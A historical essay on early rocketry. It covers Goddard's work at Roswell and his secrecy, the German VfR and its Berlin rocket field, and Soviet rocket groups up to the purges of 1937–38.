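On 17 July 1929 Goddard launched a rocket at Auburn carrying a barometer, a thermometer and a small camera. According to Clark University, it rose 90 feet, crashed and set the grass on fire. Someone watching from a distance took it for a burning aeroplane, and the newspapers picked up the story. The barometer and the camera survived. Goddard moved his tests to Fort Devens, an army post in Massachusetts, where the winter made it hard to get equipment in and out.

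The aviator Charles Lindbergh, who had flown alone across the Atlantic in 1927, became interested in Goddard's work around this time. The usual explanation is that he heard of Goddard through the publicity over the fire. The astronaut Buzz Aldrin insisted in 2011 that his father, a former student of Goddard's, had introduced the two men. Goddard did correspond with the elder Aldrin between 1925 and 1930, so the story is possible but unproven.

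Lindbergh asked Daniel Guggenheim, a mining magnate who was already paying for aviation research, to fund Goddard's work. In 1930 Guggenheim funded two years, with two more if an advisory committee approved. Biographers usually put the total promised at $100,000. The Carnegie Institution of Washington helped pay for the move to New Mexico, and Clark University gave Goddard leave.

The committee approved the second two years in May 1932, but Guggenheim had died and the Depression had cut off the money. Goddard went back to teaching in Worcester, where a Smithsonian grant supported laboratory work in 1932–33 and a grant from the Daniel and Florence Guggenheim Foundation supported more in 1933–34. In August 1934 the foundation paid for him to return to New Mexico, and its support continued until 1941.

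Launius and Coopersmith, in *Goddard and the 1920s space craze*, describe the Guggenheim money as a $183,500 grant that Lindbergh secured in 1930. The family and its foundation made several grants, so this is more likely the total, which works out to less than $20,000 a year. The total was still a lot for one experimenter, nearly 37 times what the Smithsonian had first given Goddard.

### Flights at Roswell

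Goddard chose Roswell for its clear air, light winds, level ground, and access to power and transport. In September 1930 his team built a 30-by-55-foot workshop and, about 15 miles away, set up the 60-foot launching tower from Massachusetts. They used a shorter tower near the workshop for static tests.

The table lists some of his flights, mostly from his 1936 report. NASA's *Early Rockets* gives the height for November 1936, and historian Frank Winter's Smithsonian magazine article *Robert Goddard Was the Father of American Rocketry* gives the record of March 1937.

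| Date | Height (feet) | Top speed (mph) | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1930 | 2,000 | 500 | Rocket 11 feet long, weighing 33.5 pounds |
| 19 April 1932 | 135 | – | First flight with a gyroscope |
| Early 1935 | 1,000 | over 700 | Pendulum steering; landed 11,000 feet away |
| 28 March 1935 | 4,800 | 550 | Gyroscope; landed 13,000 feet away |
| 31 May 1935 | 7,500 | – | Gyroscope |
| 29 October 1935 | 4,000 | – | Gyroscope |
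| November 1936 | 200 | – | Four engines |
| March 1937 | about 9,000 | – | His highest flight |

The speeds show that steering limited the early flights more than engine power did. Without air resistance, a body moving straight up at 700 miles per hour would coast another 16,000 feet. Drag would reduce that considerably, but the rocket with pendulum steering rose only 1,000 feet in all, so it wasted most of its speed flying sideways. In the first gyroscope flight of 1935, the rocket also travelled much farther sideways than upward, although Goddard could see it turning back towards the vertical.

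Goddard measured heights with a recording telescope 3,000 feet from the tower. An observer kept it pointed at the rocket while two pencils traced the telescope's angles on a moving strip of paper. A single telescope gives only the rocket's direction, so the heights are estimates, and they were least reliable when the rocket flew directly towards or away from the observer. This may be why sources disagree about his record height, which Smithsonian magazine puts at some 9,000 feet and NASA at 2,400 metres, or about 7,900 feet.

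Clark's catalogue of Goddard and Pendray (1970), *The Papers of Robert H. Goddard*, credits Goddard with the first rocket flight faster than sound, sometime between 1934 and 1937. His 1936 report claims only "over 700 miles per hour", which does not establish this, because sound travels at about 760 miles per hour in mild air.

Many of Goddard's attempts failed. According to the Sands Point Preserve Conservancy, Lindbergh and Harry Guggenheim, Daniel's son, came to Roswell on 23 September 1935 to see a launch, but a technical fault kept the rocket on the ground. They still had faith in him because earlier rockets of the same type had flown. The four-engine rocket of November 1936 weighed more and gained almost nothing.

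Goddard wanted a reliable engine first, then stable flight, and only then a light rocket, because he thought it useless to save weight before the rocket could hold a vertical course. His rockets of 1934 and 1935 weighed between 58 and 85 pounds, and he made no effort to lighten them. His engine could therefore have taken a lighter rocket higher, but because he left weight until last, he had not seriously started on the mass ratio after twenty years.

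In 1938 he switched from pressurized tanks to turbine-driven pumps. A larger engine reached 985 pounds (447 kilograms) of thrust in January 1941. The pump-fed rockets that flew in 1940 and 1941 rose only a few hundred feet. He left Roswell in 1942 to develop engines for the navy, including rockets to help aeroplanes take off. According to Nordling, he had made 34 flights since 1926, an average of just over two a year.

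### Was he secretive?

The older view is that Goddard withdrew from publicity because newspapers had ridiculed him. Nordling, The Space Review, and Launius and Coopersmith still describe such a retreat. His biographer David Clary thinks he instead courted the press, hoping to raise money. According to Siddiqi, Clary also suspects that after 1923 Goddard wanted to show he was ahead of Hermann Oberth, who was starting to win praise for similar ideas.

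Both views have good evidence because Goddard was willing to talk about his aims, and later his results, but guarded the engineering. He wrote for magazines, answered letters from several countries and gave a rocket to the Smithsonian in 1935. But his helpers had to swear never to reveal details of their work, on pain of dismissal, and he had his notebooks notarised because he feared that Germans and Russians would steal his inventions. The rocket he gave to the Smithsonian stayed in storage until after the war, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Reaching Toward Space*. *Liquid-Propellant Rocket Development*, his 1936 report, reached a wide readership when *Scientific American* reprinted it, but it contains heights, speeds and thrusts with almost no instructions for building anything. In it he promised fuller papers once he had reached his main goals, but he published none. His research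 notes came out only after his death, as Goddard (1948), *Rocket development*.

Ridicule explains little of this. Goddard was applying for patents in 1913, and he wrote in his monograph that he had done so partly because his ideas had military value. Both the applications and the monograph came before any newspaper mocked him. He chose Roswell for practical reasons and went back to Worcester when the money ran out. The ridicule may have made him more careful, as Winter thinks, but he was already guarding his ideas. The sympathetic version of his life also calls for caution, because much of the published record passed through Esther Goddard's hands. Clark's catalogue describes her as devoting the rest of her life to promoting his legend. According to *Esther Goddard* (Launius and Coopersmith, 2026), much of his research could have disappeared without her. She also secured patents for work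 he had left behind.

### What secrecy and a small team cost him

Goddard employed assistants and never had an equal partner. A photograph from April 1932 shows four of his helpers: a former student, his wife's brother, a welder and a machinist. His patrons did not press him to change this arrangement. Charles Abbot of the Smithsonian, in recommending support for Goddard, wrote that he could be trusted to proceed "in any way that seems best to him". The advisory committee was made up mostly of scientists and included no engine builders.

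In 1936 Frank Malina, a student starting a rocket project at the California Institute of Technology, visited Roswell. Goddard was polite but showed him only some hardware. Goddard later wrote to Robert Millikan, the head of the institute, that he could not hand over years of unfinished work "for use as a student's thesis". This was reasonable for an inventor, but Malina's adviser, the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, thought it a mistake, and said that with secrecy "one can easily go in the wrong direction and never know it".

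Goddard's engine cooling is a good test of that remark. He dropped regenerative cooling after trying it in 1923, and in 1938 James Wyld made it work with almost no money. Goddard had a workshop, a test range and years of flight experience, which Wyld's friends in the American Rocket Society lacked. He might well have returned to the better method sooner if he and Wyld had discussed their work. Sharing his work would also have let other people check his reasoning about pendulums.

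Lack of money is the other explanation. In 1924 Goddard told the Soviet science writer Yakov Perelman that it was the only obstacle to his Moon rocket. He had not yet flown anything, and the Guggenheims later gave him far more money than he had ever had, yet he still got nowhere near the Moon. But he was right that his budget was too small for the goal. The V-2 took hundreds if not thousands of scientists, engineers and technicians, and openness could not have turned Goddard's workshop of five people into an organization of that size. More openness might have brought him collaborators, and perhaps faster progress on engines, but the American government of the 1930s showed little interest in paying for large rockets.

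### Did the Germans learn from him?

In the spring of 1945 Goddard examined parts of captured V-2s and became convinced that the Germans had stolen his ideas. Many people have believed it since. *Did the Germans Learn from Goddard?* (Winter, 2014) traces the belief into NASA publications and tests it against German documents and statements by men who built the missile. In a later Smithsonian magazine article, Winter concludes that the Germans worked independently and had no need to copy anything.

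The dates support him. The German army began its rocket work in 1929 and turned to liquid fuels by 1931, while Goddard kept his 1926 flight private until 1936 and released few technical details even then. By 1934 the army's A-2 rocket had about twice the thrust of his best engine:

| | Goddard | German army |
|---|---|---|
| Best thrust by 1934 | 289 pounds | about 600 pounds (A-2) |
| Best height by 1934 | 2,000 feet | 2.3 miles (A-2) |
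| Best thrust by 1941 | 985 pounds | 3,305 pounds (A-5) |
| Best height by 1941 | about 9,000 feet | 7.5 miles (A-5) |

The V-2's engine produced about 55,000 pounds of thrust, 56 times as much as Goddard ever achieved. The V-2's gyroscopes had to guide it to a distant target, while Goddard's only kept a rocket upright.

The V-2 steered partly with vanes in its exhaust, and Goddard had patented gyroscope-controlled vanes of that kind in September 1932. The patent was public, so the Germans could have known of the idea, but the evidence does not show that they took it from him. They would also have needed to develop the patent sketch into a system that worked on a 13-tonne missile. Nordling reports that Wernher von Braun, who directed the V-2's development, said Goddard had "blazed the trail". Praise from a German engineer working in America after the war is weak evidence about what his team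 had read in 1934.

Oberth certainly knew the 1919 monograph, and Launius and Coopersmith count him and von Braun among the people it inspired. That inspiration added to the enthusiasm that helped create the German rocket movement, but it is different from supplying a design.

Winter's further claim that Goddard's rocketry had no real effect on his field during the war or afterwards is a little too strong. Goddard's wartime navy work led to a variable-thrust engine later used in the Bell X-2 rocket plane, and Malina and Smith (1938), in *Flight Analysis of the Sounding Rocket*, matched the engine efficiencies in their calculations to results that Goddard and Eugen Sänger had reported. But American rocket engineers after the war did build mainly on the V-2. Goddard's reputation had a wider influence than his rockets. In 1958 the Soviet chief designer Sergei Korolev cited Goddard's Moon rocket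 of the 1920s, which had never existed, when he asked his government to approve a probe to the Moon. The probe struck the Moon the following year.

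## The German spaceflight society and the Berlin rocket field

In the late 1920s space travel by rocket became a popular craze in Germany, before anyone there had publicly flown a liquid-fuelled rocket. Enthusiasts founded the Verein für Raumschiffahrt (VfR) in 1927, opened a test field in Berlin in 1930 and flew small rockets to a height of about a mile. The society had almost no money, and by 1934 it had collapsed and the army had hired several of its best people.

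### From Oberth's book to the cinema

Few people could follow the mathematics in Hermann Oberth's 1923 book, so most Germans met his ideas through Max Valier. In 1924 Valier published a popular account, *Der Vorstoß in den Weltenraum* ("The Advance into Space"), with Oberth's publisher, and many articles followed. John Lienhard writes in *German Rocketry*, a short University of Houston radio essay, that Valier did not really understand rockets and tried to improve on Oberth's facts, until Oberth ended their collaboration.

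Supporters and opponents of rocket flight meanwhile argued in German magazines. The Berlin science writer Willy Ley, who became the society's main publicist, called this dispute the "battle of the formulas". It peaked in 1924 and was over by mid-1928, according to T. N. Zhelnina's foreword to Potočnik's *The Problem of Space Travel* (1929), a book about space stations by a retired Austrian officer.

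Valier and Oberth also disagreed about how to reach space. Valier wanted to put rockets on existing vehicles first and work up from there. Oberth thought this approach would fail and that engineers would have to design new machines for great heights and speeds.

Valier's plan appealed to Fritz von Opel, heir to a car company, who saw its publicity value. Friedrich Sander, a maker of powder rockets, supplied the motors. They showed their first rocket car in April 1928, and in May von Opel drove another at about 230 kilometres per hour on the AVUS, a race track in Berlin. On 11 June Friedrich Stamer flew a glider about 1.5 kilometres with two powder rockets.

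Rockets are an inefficient way to drive a car. At 230 kilometres per hour (64 metres per second), with gas leaving the motor at 1,000 metres per second, only about an eighth of the energy in the jet goes into moving the car. The share rises as the vehicle's speed approaches that of the exhaust, so rockets suit only very fast machines. The cars also ran on powder, so their builders learned nothing about liquid fuels from them, but the cars convinced many people that a rocket could push a vehicle. In 1928 the aviation magazine *Flugsport* ran an article whose title urged rocket enthusiasts to talk less and work more.

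Fritz Lang's silent film *Frau im Mond* ("Woman in the Moon") was the high point of the craze. Oberth advised Lang on it, and according to History of Information it was the first film to present the basics of rocketry to a mass audience. It opened on 15 October 1929 at the Ufa-Palast in Berlin, the largest cinema in Germany. According to Geppert and Siebeneichner's *‚Lieux de l’Avenir‘. Zur Lokalgeschichte des Weltraumdenkens* (2017), the film company's advertising chief covered the front of the building with more than a thousand light bulbs as stars, and a model rocket flew across them repeatedly from the Earth to the Moon and back.

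Lang also wanted to launch a real rocket for the premiere. He hired Oberth to build it and Rudolf Nebel, an engineer and former fighter pilot, to help. Oberth was a theorist with little workshop experience, and he had only a few months. An explosion during his experiments injured him, and the rocket never left the ground. The builders blamed its size and weight and decided to start again with much smaller rockets.

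Oberth's earnings from the film still allowed him to finish the enlarged 1929 edition of his book, which he dedicated to Lang and the screenwriter, Thea von Harbou. The book won the first REP-Hirsch prize, an astronautics award that Robert Esnault-Pelterie had helped set up in France.

### Why the craze took hold

The best-known explanation of Germany's spaceflight craze is the historian Michael Neufeld's 1990 article "Weimar Culture and Futuristic Technology". It treats the craze as a product of the Weimar Republic, the German state of 1919 to 1933. Writers, advertisers and film-makers sold space travel to a public that loved new machines and spectacle, and nationalism added to the appeal in a country that had lost the First World War.

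There is good evidence for the nationalism. In 1930 Nebel promised that solving the rocket problem would restore Germany's former standing in the world in a single step. Ley hoped that Germany, which had made the first spaceflight film in a studio, would soon shoot one in space. Geppert and Siebeneichner add that aeroplanes, and later rockets, attracted people who wanted to regain Germany's position without breaking the Treaty of Versailles, which limited its armed forces.

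Brandau challenges the starting date, arguing that in the two decades before the First World War, cheap German fiction had already moved from fantastic plots to the question of whether spaceships were technically possible, and had presented the spaceship as the successor to the airship. This helps to explain why the idea already seemed familiar to Valier's readers, but not why Germany had no rocket societies or sensational experiments before the late 1920s, as Brandau accepts. Those came only after Oberth had supplied calculations and Valier, Opel and Lang had supplied publicity.

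It is also unclear how much the nationalism mattered to the enthusiasts themselves. *Die „Narren von Tegel“* (Siebeneichner, 2017), the fullest account of the Berlin field, leaves open whether they meant it or used it to attract money. The society's journal also honoured Tsiolkovsky and Esnault-Pelterie, and in 1930 a Berlin radio programme called on "planetarians of all countries" to unite. Soviet excitement about Goddard in 1924 had been just as intense, so a space craze could arise without a national defeat.

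### The society

Johannes Winkler, an engineer, founded the VfR with Valier and a few others in a tavern in Breslau (now Wrocław in Poland) in the summer of 1927. Its statutes committed it to preparing for spaceflight and, if possible, sending expeditions to neighbouring worlds. Winkler was the first president. Oberth succeeded him in late 1929, with Ley as vice-president. Other members included Walter Hohmann, Nebel and Klaus Riedel, a young mechanic who became Nebel's closest colleague. Wernher von Braun joined in 1930 as an 18-year-old student.

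The society published a journal, *Die Rakete* ("The Rocket"), from 1927 to 1929. At least three issues must have appeared in 1928, because Siebeneichner cites one from January and Zhelnina cites others from March and October, although daviddarling.info's *Verein für Raumschiffahrt* describes it as appearing twice a year. The journal helped keep a scattered movement together, but Potočnik left the society's letters unanswered even after *Die Rakete* printed a chapter of his book.

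The society's main regular income was members' dues. daviddarling.info gives about 500 members, while Siebeneichner puts the peak at little more than 700 paying members. During 1931, as the Depression deepened, membership fell to 300.

### A rocket field on borrowed ground

In September 1930 the Defence Ministry and the city let Nebel use an abandoned ammunition depot in Reinickendorf, on the northern edge of Berlin, for a nominal rent. The site covered four square kilometres. Its buildings suited engine tests because they had walls half a metre thick and earth banks as high as the roofs to contain explosions. Earlier that year the army had secretly given Nebel 5,000 marks, worth about $1,200, or a quarter of the Smithsonian's first grant to Goddard.

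Ley named the place the Raketenflugplatz, or "rocket airfield", and a sign with that name was one of the first things the group put up. Von Braun recalled people joking that they had a rocket airfield but no rocket. Local newspapers called the group the "fools of Tegel", after the neighbouring district, and Ley invented that name too, according to Siebeneichner.

Newspapers made the Berlin rocket field sound like a great enterprise. Riedel, who lived there, wrote to his grandmother in November 1930 that it was one, because the group was building almost everything "without a penny". He also asked her for mattresses, blankets, two stoves, old jackets and kitchen towels.

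In 1931 Nebel told visiting journalists that the site and its buildings were a gift, the oxygen was free, donors had given the machines and instruments, and everyone worked without pay. The Depression helped him, because skilled men without jobs could give him their time. Paul Ehmayr, a precision mechanic, had left Austria because of unemployment and joined the engine builders in 1930. Women made the rockets' parachutes in a sewing room on the site.

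Unpaid labour let the group test often. By the end of 1931 it counted 87 launches and 270 engine tests at the field, about four engine tests a week. Goddard, with paid assistants and a far larger budget, made 34 flights in fifteen years. Many of the Berlin launches were brief hops, but the group could ruin an engine, build another and test again within days.

Even with gifts and volunteers, the group was short of good measuring instruments. Nebel also told a Cologne magazine that the group could not afford pure enough propellants and that impurities might cause an explosion, so the man who filled the oxygen tank wore a home-made asbestos suit. The magazine put the suit on its cover, but its reporters thought the engine looked unimpressive.

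The need for money probably led the group to favour launches over measurement. It had given 32 demonstrations by the end of 1931, nine of them for a paying public, and spectators preferred a launch to an engine on a stand. Nebel also made ambitious promises. According to a 1933 drawing, probably by him, a rocket from Berlin could reach any point on Earth within 50 minutes. The time was about right, since a satellite skimming the Earth would travel halfway around it in 42 minutes, but the group's rockets had flown little farther than the width of the field.

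### Engines and flights

The group had its first success before it had its field. The official test of Oberth's cone-jet engine, which produced 7 kilograms of thrust, took place on 23 July 1930 at the state chemical and technical institute in Berlin. It gave the group something to show possible donors.

It came two months after Valier's death. He had moved from powder to liquid fuels and was working with two engineers, Walter Riedel (no relation to Klaus) and Arthur Rudolph, at the Heylandt oxygen company in Berlin. On 17 May 1930 an engine exploded on the test stand and killed him at the age of 35. Both engineers later worked on rockets for the army.

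Nebel and Klaus Riedel next built the Mirak, short for "minimum rocket". It had a body about a foot long with liquid oxygen in the head, and a three-foot tail that held the gasoline. They tested it on Riedel's grandparents' farm at Bernstadt in Saxony. The table lists the main experiments that followed the cone-jet, with heights and distances mostly from daviddarling.info.

| Date | Rocket | Result |
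|---|---|---|
| August 1930 | Mirak 1 | Short, successful static test |
| 7 September 1930 | Mirak 1 | Oxygen tank burst |
| 14 March 1931 | Winkler's HW-1 | Rose 60 to 90 metres |
| Spring 1931 | Mirak 2 | About 32 kilograms of thrust for 10 seconds; later exploded |
| 14 May 1931 | Repulsor 1 | Rose about 60 metres |
| 23 May 1931 | Repulsor 2 | Rose about 60 metres and travelled 600 |
| Early June 1931 | Repulsor 3 | Rose at least 600 metres; lost its parachute and crashed |
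| August 1931 | Repulsor 4 | Rose about 1,000 metres and landed by parachute |

Winkler worked apart from the Berlin group, funded by the businessman Hugo Hückel. His first rocket was about two feet long and a foot wide and burned liquid methane with liquid oxygen. Its flight near Dessau in March 1931 is usually counted as the first by a liquid-fuelled rocket in Europe, although some writers credit Sander with flights in 1929. In October 1932 Winkler's larger second rocket caught fire just after launch.

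The Berlin group flew a rocket two months after Winkler, partly by accident. Siebeneichner describes the flight of 14 May 1931, Ascension Day, as an unintended launch of the Mirak 2, but daviddarling.info identifies the rocket as the first Repulsor, which had a new aluminium motor surrounded by water. Ley took the name Repulsor from Kurd Lasswitz's novel about the Martians. Siebeneichner also says the rocket travelled 600 metres, but that distance probably belongs to the flight of 23 May. The group celebrated the 14 May flight as a breakthrough, since Goddard had told hardly anyone about his 1926 flight.

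Later Repulsor 4s reached about a mile (1.6 kilometres). If these rough figures are close, unpaid amateurs had beaten Goddard, whose best flight until 1935 reached 2,000 feet. Like him, they had trouble keeping their rockets on course, and one reportedly landed on the roof of the police barracks next door. According to a story that Siebeneichner does not vouch for, Berlin's police president came to investigate, watched an engine run and left praising the group.

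In April 1931 Ley wrote in a Berlin newspaper that the builders only had to make their small rockets big enough to get any performance they wanted, "even the Moon rocket". The rocket equation shows that this was wrong, because size alone adds no delta-v. A rocket needs a speed of about 180 metres per second to coast up to 1.6 kilometres, ignoring air resistance, and orbit takes more than forty times as much. Increasing delta-v required lighter tanks, faster exhaust and extra stages, which the group had no means of developing.

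Foreign enthusiasts still learned from the field. Edward Pendray of the American Interplanetary Society visited in April 1931 and took home a detailed description of the test stand. In January 1934, when the German society had almost ceased to exist, Philip Cleator of the British Interplanetary Society visited and signed a cooperation agreement with Ley. Siebeneichner concludes that the field mattered less for practical progress than as a place where people from different countries met. That undervalues the engine tests, which trained several men who later built much larger engines, but he is right that the rockets themselves did not lead directly to later designs.

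### The demonstration for the army

Army officers visited the field repeatedly. On a visit in the spring of 1932, they asked for measurements that the society could not supply. They later gave Nebel a secret contract to fly a rocket at Kummersdorf, an artillery range about 40 kilometres from Berlin. Nebel kept the contract from the society's board, including Ley.

On 22 June 1932 Nebel, Klaus Riedel and von Braun took a rocket to the range. Nebel had promised a height of 3.5 kilometres, but the rocket went badly off course. According to Siebeneichner, it reached 600 metres and came down about 1,300 metres away; by another account it was already flying level after 30 metres.

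The officers had little reason to pay for more of this work. They had seen a rocket that its builders could not steer or describe in numbers. They also needed secrecy, while Nebel depended on publicity.

They were still interested in liquid fuels, and within two days they were planning their own test stand at Kummersdorf. Instead of supporting the society, they began to hire its members one by one, starting with von Braun, who was 20. They offered him the chance to write a doctoral thesis on rocket combustion at Kummersdorf. The site had impressed him, and he remembered it as full of tracking cameras and other devices that he and his friends had not known existed.

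Nebel later noted that von Braun's father had become a government minister that same June. The connection may have helped, but Nebel had lost his own chance with the army and was hardly neutral. The officers soon told von Braun that he could bring anyone he liked, which suggests that they wanted trained people more than a minister's son. The University of Houston's essay describes a 1930 photograph of Oberth, von Braun and others around a small rocket as showing the "military rocket group", but the photograph seems to be the well-known picture of the VfR's members, taken about two years before the army hired any of them.

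After the war, von Braun compared his group with the early aviators, who had sought military money for their own ends with few moral scruples. He wrote that the only question was how to milk "the golden cow" most successfully. By then he had reason to play down what he had known of the army's aims, but in 1932 the army was the only body in Germany offering to pay for bigger engines. He submitted his thesis in April 1934, with Potočnik's book in its bibliography.

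### How the society ended

The society ended gradually. Its membership fell by more than half during 1931, before the army demonstration and before Hitler came to power in January 1933. In early 1933 Nebel got new funding from the city of Magdeburg, which wanted the publicity of launching the first passenger in a rocket.

The promoter, Franz Mengering, believed in the hollow-Earth doctrine, which holds that people live on the inside of a sphere with the sky at its centre, and he hoped the flight would prove it. Nebel and his colleagues saw the project as a way to pay for their own experiments, as they had seen Lang's film, and believed in neither the doctrine nor the flight. They chose one of their own, Kurt Heinisch, as the pilot, but soon dropped plans for a passenger, and the project ended after a series of partly successful test launches.

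By then the leaders had fallen out. Ley and other officers learned of Nebel's dealings with the army, accused him of misusing money and resigned. The authorities closed the field in 1933, citing a large water bill that the society owed the city. According to daviddarling.info, work stopped during the winter of 1933–34, and in January 1934 the army turned the site back into an ammunition dump.

The new government also banned private rocket experiments and public discussion of rockets. Members who wanted to keep working on rockets had to join the army's programme, as Klaus Riedel did. Ley left for the United States in 1935. Nebel lobbied Nazi leaders with a brochure on "rocket torpedoes", and the police arrested him in mid-1934, when Hitler was purging his own movement. They released him after a few days. The reason for his arrest remains unclear.

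Siebeneichner attributes the field's closure more to the loss of members and the accusations against Nebel than to the usual explanation, a raid by the Gestapo, the secret police, in the summer of 1934. He regards the story of the raid closing the field as part of its legend. The quarrels, the unpaid bill and the loss of the site all came before that summer, which supports his view. He also finds that the society formally existed until 1941, although other accounts say that the authorities struck it off the register in 1934. State control still mattered, because it prevented anyone from starting again.

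Siebeneichner suggests that the story of the raid survived because it let people blame outsiders for the end. After 1945 it also let men who had built the V-2 trace spaceflight back to a peaceful amateur field in Berlin rather than to the army's missile works.

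## Soviet rocket groups and the purge of 1937–38

Soviet rocketry began separately in two cities. In Moscow, students, engineers and inventors who wanted to reach other planets formed societies. In Leningrad, the army ran a small laboratory that developed powder rockets as weapons. The army merged the two groups into one institute in 1933. Four years later the NKVD, Stalin's political police, began arresting its staff. It shot the director and the chief engineer and imprisoned the leading designers of liquid-fuelled rockets.

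### The Moscow enthusiasts

Fridrikh Tsander and other enthusiasts founded the Society for the Study of Interplanetary Communications in 1924, three years before the German society. "Communications" meant travel between planets. On 1 October 1924, while rumours about Goddard's Moon rocket were still going round, the astronomer V. V. Sharonov explained at a society lecture what Goddard was really doing. According to Siddiqi, the 30-kopeck tickets sold out and mounted police had to control the people who could not get in, so Sharonov spoke again on 4 and 5 October. The society had no workshop and soon broke up.

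From April to June 1927 a second group, the Association of Inventors, held an exhibition of rockets and spaceships in Moscow. The group's members were students, workers and unemployed people. They gave separate corners to Tsiolkovsky, Tsander, Goddard, Oberth, Valier and Hohmann, and built a model of one of Goddard's rockets from his published articles. An organiser told the *New York Times* that he would fly to the Moon that September in a machine 30 metres long, but showed the reporter only a wooden model and some plans.

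These groups built nothing that could fly, but they worked in a country that encouraged inventors. Popular science magazines praised lone inventors, and an army office assessed proposals from any citizen, so someone with a rocket design could hope for state money.

In 1931 Tsander and Sergei Korolev, a 24-year-old aircraft designer and glider pilot, helped set up the volunteer group GIRD. They persuaded Osoaviakhim, a huge state-sponsored society that prepared civilians for war, to pay for it. Tsander wanted to go to Mars in a ship that would melt down its own wings and burn the metal as fuel. Korolev wanted to put a rocket engine on a glider, a much more feasible project. He took charge of the group in 1932.

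GIRD worked in a Moscow basement with curtained windows and tested its equipment behind thick stone walls. Members joked that the initials stood for "group of engineers working for nothing". In October 1932 Leonid Dushkin, a 22-year-old physics graduate, joined to help Tsander with calculations. Tsander died of typhus in March 1933, before any of the group's rockets had flown.

### The army's laboratory

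The chemical engineer Nikolai Tikhomirov offered the Soviet government a rocket weapon in 1919, and in 1921 the army gave him a laboratory. It later moved to Leningrad, and in 1928 it became the Gas Dynamics Laboratory, or GDL.

Tikhomirov wanted to use smokeless powder. A gun needs small grains that burn almost at once, but a rocket needs thick sticks that burn steadily for about a second. Makers of powder for guns softened it with a solvent that later evaporated, and thick pieces cracked as they dried. The laboratory used TNT as the solvent instead. TNT stays in the finished powder, so the laboratory could press thick sticks. In March 1928 one of its rockets flew about 1,300 metres.

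After Tikhomirov died in 1930, the artillery engineer Georgi Langemak and his colleagues continued work on two rockets, named RS-82 and RS-132 after their diameters in millimetres. Ivan Kleimenov, a graduate of the air force engineering academy, became head of the laboratory in 1932.

Valentin Glushko, who joined the army's laboratory in 1929 at age 20, first tried to build an electric rocket that exploded thin metal wires with bursts of current, then turned to liquid propellants. He had written to Tsiolkovsky as a schoolboy, so the laboratory had a space enthusiast of its own. Siddiqi's *The Red Rockets' Glare*, a history of Soviet ideas about spaceflight, treats imagination and engineering as developing together throughout this period, and Glushko's career fits that view.

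### Two flights in 1933

GIRD launched its first rocket, the 09, on 17 August 1933 from an army range at Nakhabino, near Moscow. Mikhail Tikhonravov designed the rocket, which was 2.4 metres long and weighed 19 kilograms, including about 4.5 kilograms of propellant. Its thrust was less than twice its weight, so it took off slowly, accelerating at 3 to 7 metres per second squared.

Observers estimated by eye that the rocket rose 400 metres. Hot gas then broke through a joint in the engine, and the sideways jet tipped it over. It came down in a wood 18 seconds after launch. The VfR's rockets had gone four times as high two years earlier.

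Engineers today would call the 09 a hybrid because its thickened gasoline sat in the chamber from the start, though it is usually called the first Soviet liquid-fuelled rocket. The GIRD-X, which Tsander's team finished after his death, was the first Soviet rocket to carry both propellants as liquids. It burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, weighed about 30 kilograms and had a thrust of about 70 kilograms.

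The team launched the rocket on 25 November 1933. It rose about 80 metres, swung sharply off course when the engine's mounting failed, and landed about 150 metres from the launcher. The engine's thrust was more than twice the rocket's weight, which was ample for a good flight, so the failure was mechanical.

### One institute with several aims

By then GIRD no longer existed as a separate group. On 21 September 1933 Mikhail Tukhachevsky, then in charge of the army's weapons, signed an order merging it with the Leningrad group to form the Reactive Scientific Research Institute, or RNII. The economic historian Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, credits the merger largely to Tukhachevsky. In October the government moved the institute from the army to the ministry for heavy industry, which was responsible for making weapons. The Leningrad staff moved to Moscow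 early in 1934.

Kleimenov became director and Korolev his deputy, but they quarrelled within months. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *History of the Rocket Research Institute, RNII*, Korolev sent Kleimenov a harsh report about the workshop on 17 January 1934 and demanded that he dismiss its managers. Kleimenov responded by asking the Communist Party's Central Committee to dismiss Korolev. Korolev stayed but lost his post to Langemak and then headed the winged missile department.

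The quarrel was partly personal, but the institute also had to divide its money between kinds of rocket with very different prospects. Powder rockets were cheap and nearly ready for use. Harrison explains that liquid-fuelled rockets were much harder to justify to soldiers. Small ones were too weak to drive an aeroplane and too expensive to fire at a trench. A very large one might carry a bomb to a distant city, but building it would first mean paying for years of work on sizes that had no military use.

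Many officials also suspected that the liquid-fuel engineers really wanted to explore space, and Harrison thinks there was some truth in this. Rocket aircraft were outside the institute's original remit, and the institute took up Korolev's piloted plane only in 1935, after a campaign in the army and the Academy of Sciences.

The liquid-fuel engineers disagreed with each other too. Glushko preferred nitric acid, while Tikhonravov and Dushkin, from GIRD, worked with liquid oxygen. RussianSpaceWeb gives these results for the liquid-fuelled rockets that the institute flew:

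| Date | Rocket | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 1934 | 06/1, winged | Flew about 100 metres |
| Summer 1935 | 07 | Rose 3,000 metres |
| 9 May 1936 | 216, winged | Rose 600 metres and exploded |
| 15 August 1936 | Aviavnito | Rose 2,400 metres |
| 13 August 1937 | Aviavnito | Rose 3,000 metres |
| 1939 | 212, winged | Two flights, both off course |

The greatest of these heights was slightly more than Goddard's record of the same year but less than the German army's A-2 reached in 1934. The winged missiles did worse because they had to fly level towards a target. The 216 flew mostly sideways, exploding about 1.5 kilometres from its launch ramp and 1.4 kilometres off its intended course.

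### The arrests

Tukhachevsky, by then a marshal, was the first to be arrested, in May 1937, on a false charge of treason. He was dead by 12 June. His arrest endangered everyone he had promoted. By the end of 1938 the NKVD had arrested about a million and a half people across the country and shot nearly 700,000 of them.

The police arrested Kleimenov and Langemak in the autumn of 1937. Harrison dates the first arrests at the institute to October, while an encyclopedia entry, *Reactive Scientific Research Institute*, puts both men's arrests in November. According to WordDisk's *Ivan Kleymyonov*, interrogators forced false confessions from other prisoners, including Langemak, to convict Kleimenov, the institute's director. A firing squad shot Kleimenov on 10 January 1938 and Langemak a day later.

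Glushko had not been arrested, but his colleagues now turned on him. Military Review's *Hate of two constructors*, an unsigned article that takes his side, quotes the minutes of a staff meeting on 20 February 1938. Those present complained that he worked alone and had produced no engine fit for practical use in seven years. They also said that he had not denounced Langemak and Kleimenov in the months since their arrest, and that he and Langemak had given away secrets in a book about rockets. Some of the charges were petty, such as that he was seven months behind with his trade union dues and late in repaying a loan of 1,000 roubles.

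Dushkin was among Glushko's harshest critics at the meeting and later signed a report calling his work a failure. The NKVD arrested Glushko in March. On 15 August 1939 a police board that could sentence people without trial gave him eight years in a labour camp. Someone noted on his file that he should stay and work in a technical bureau, so he designed engines under guard at an aircraft factory near Moscow.

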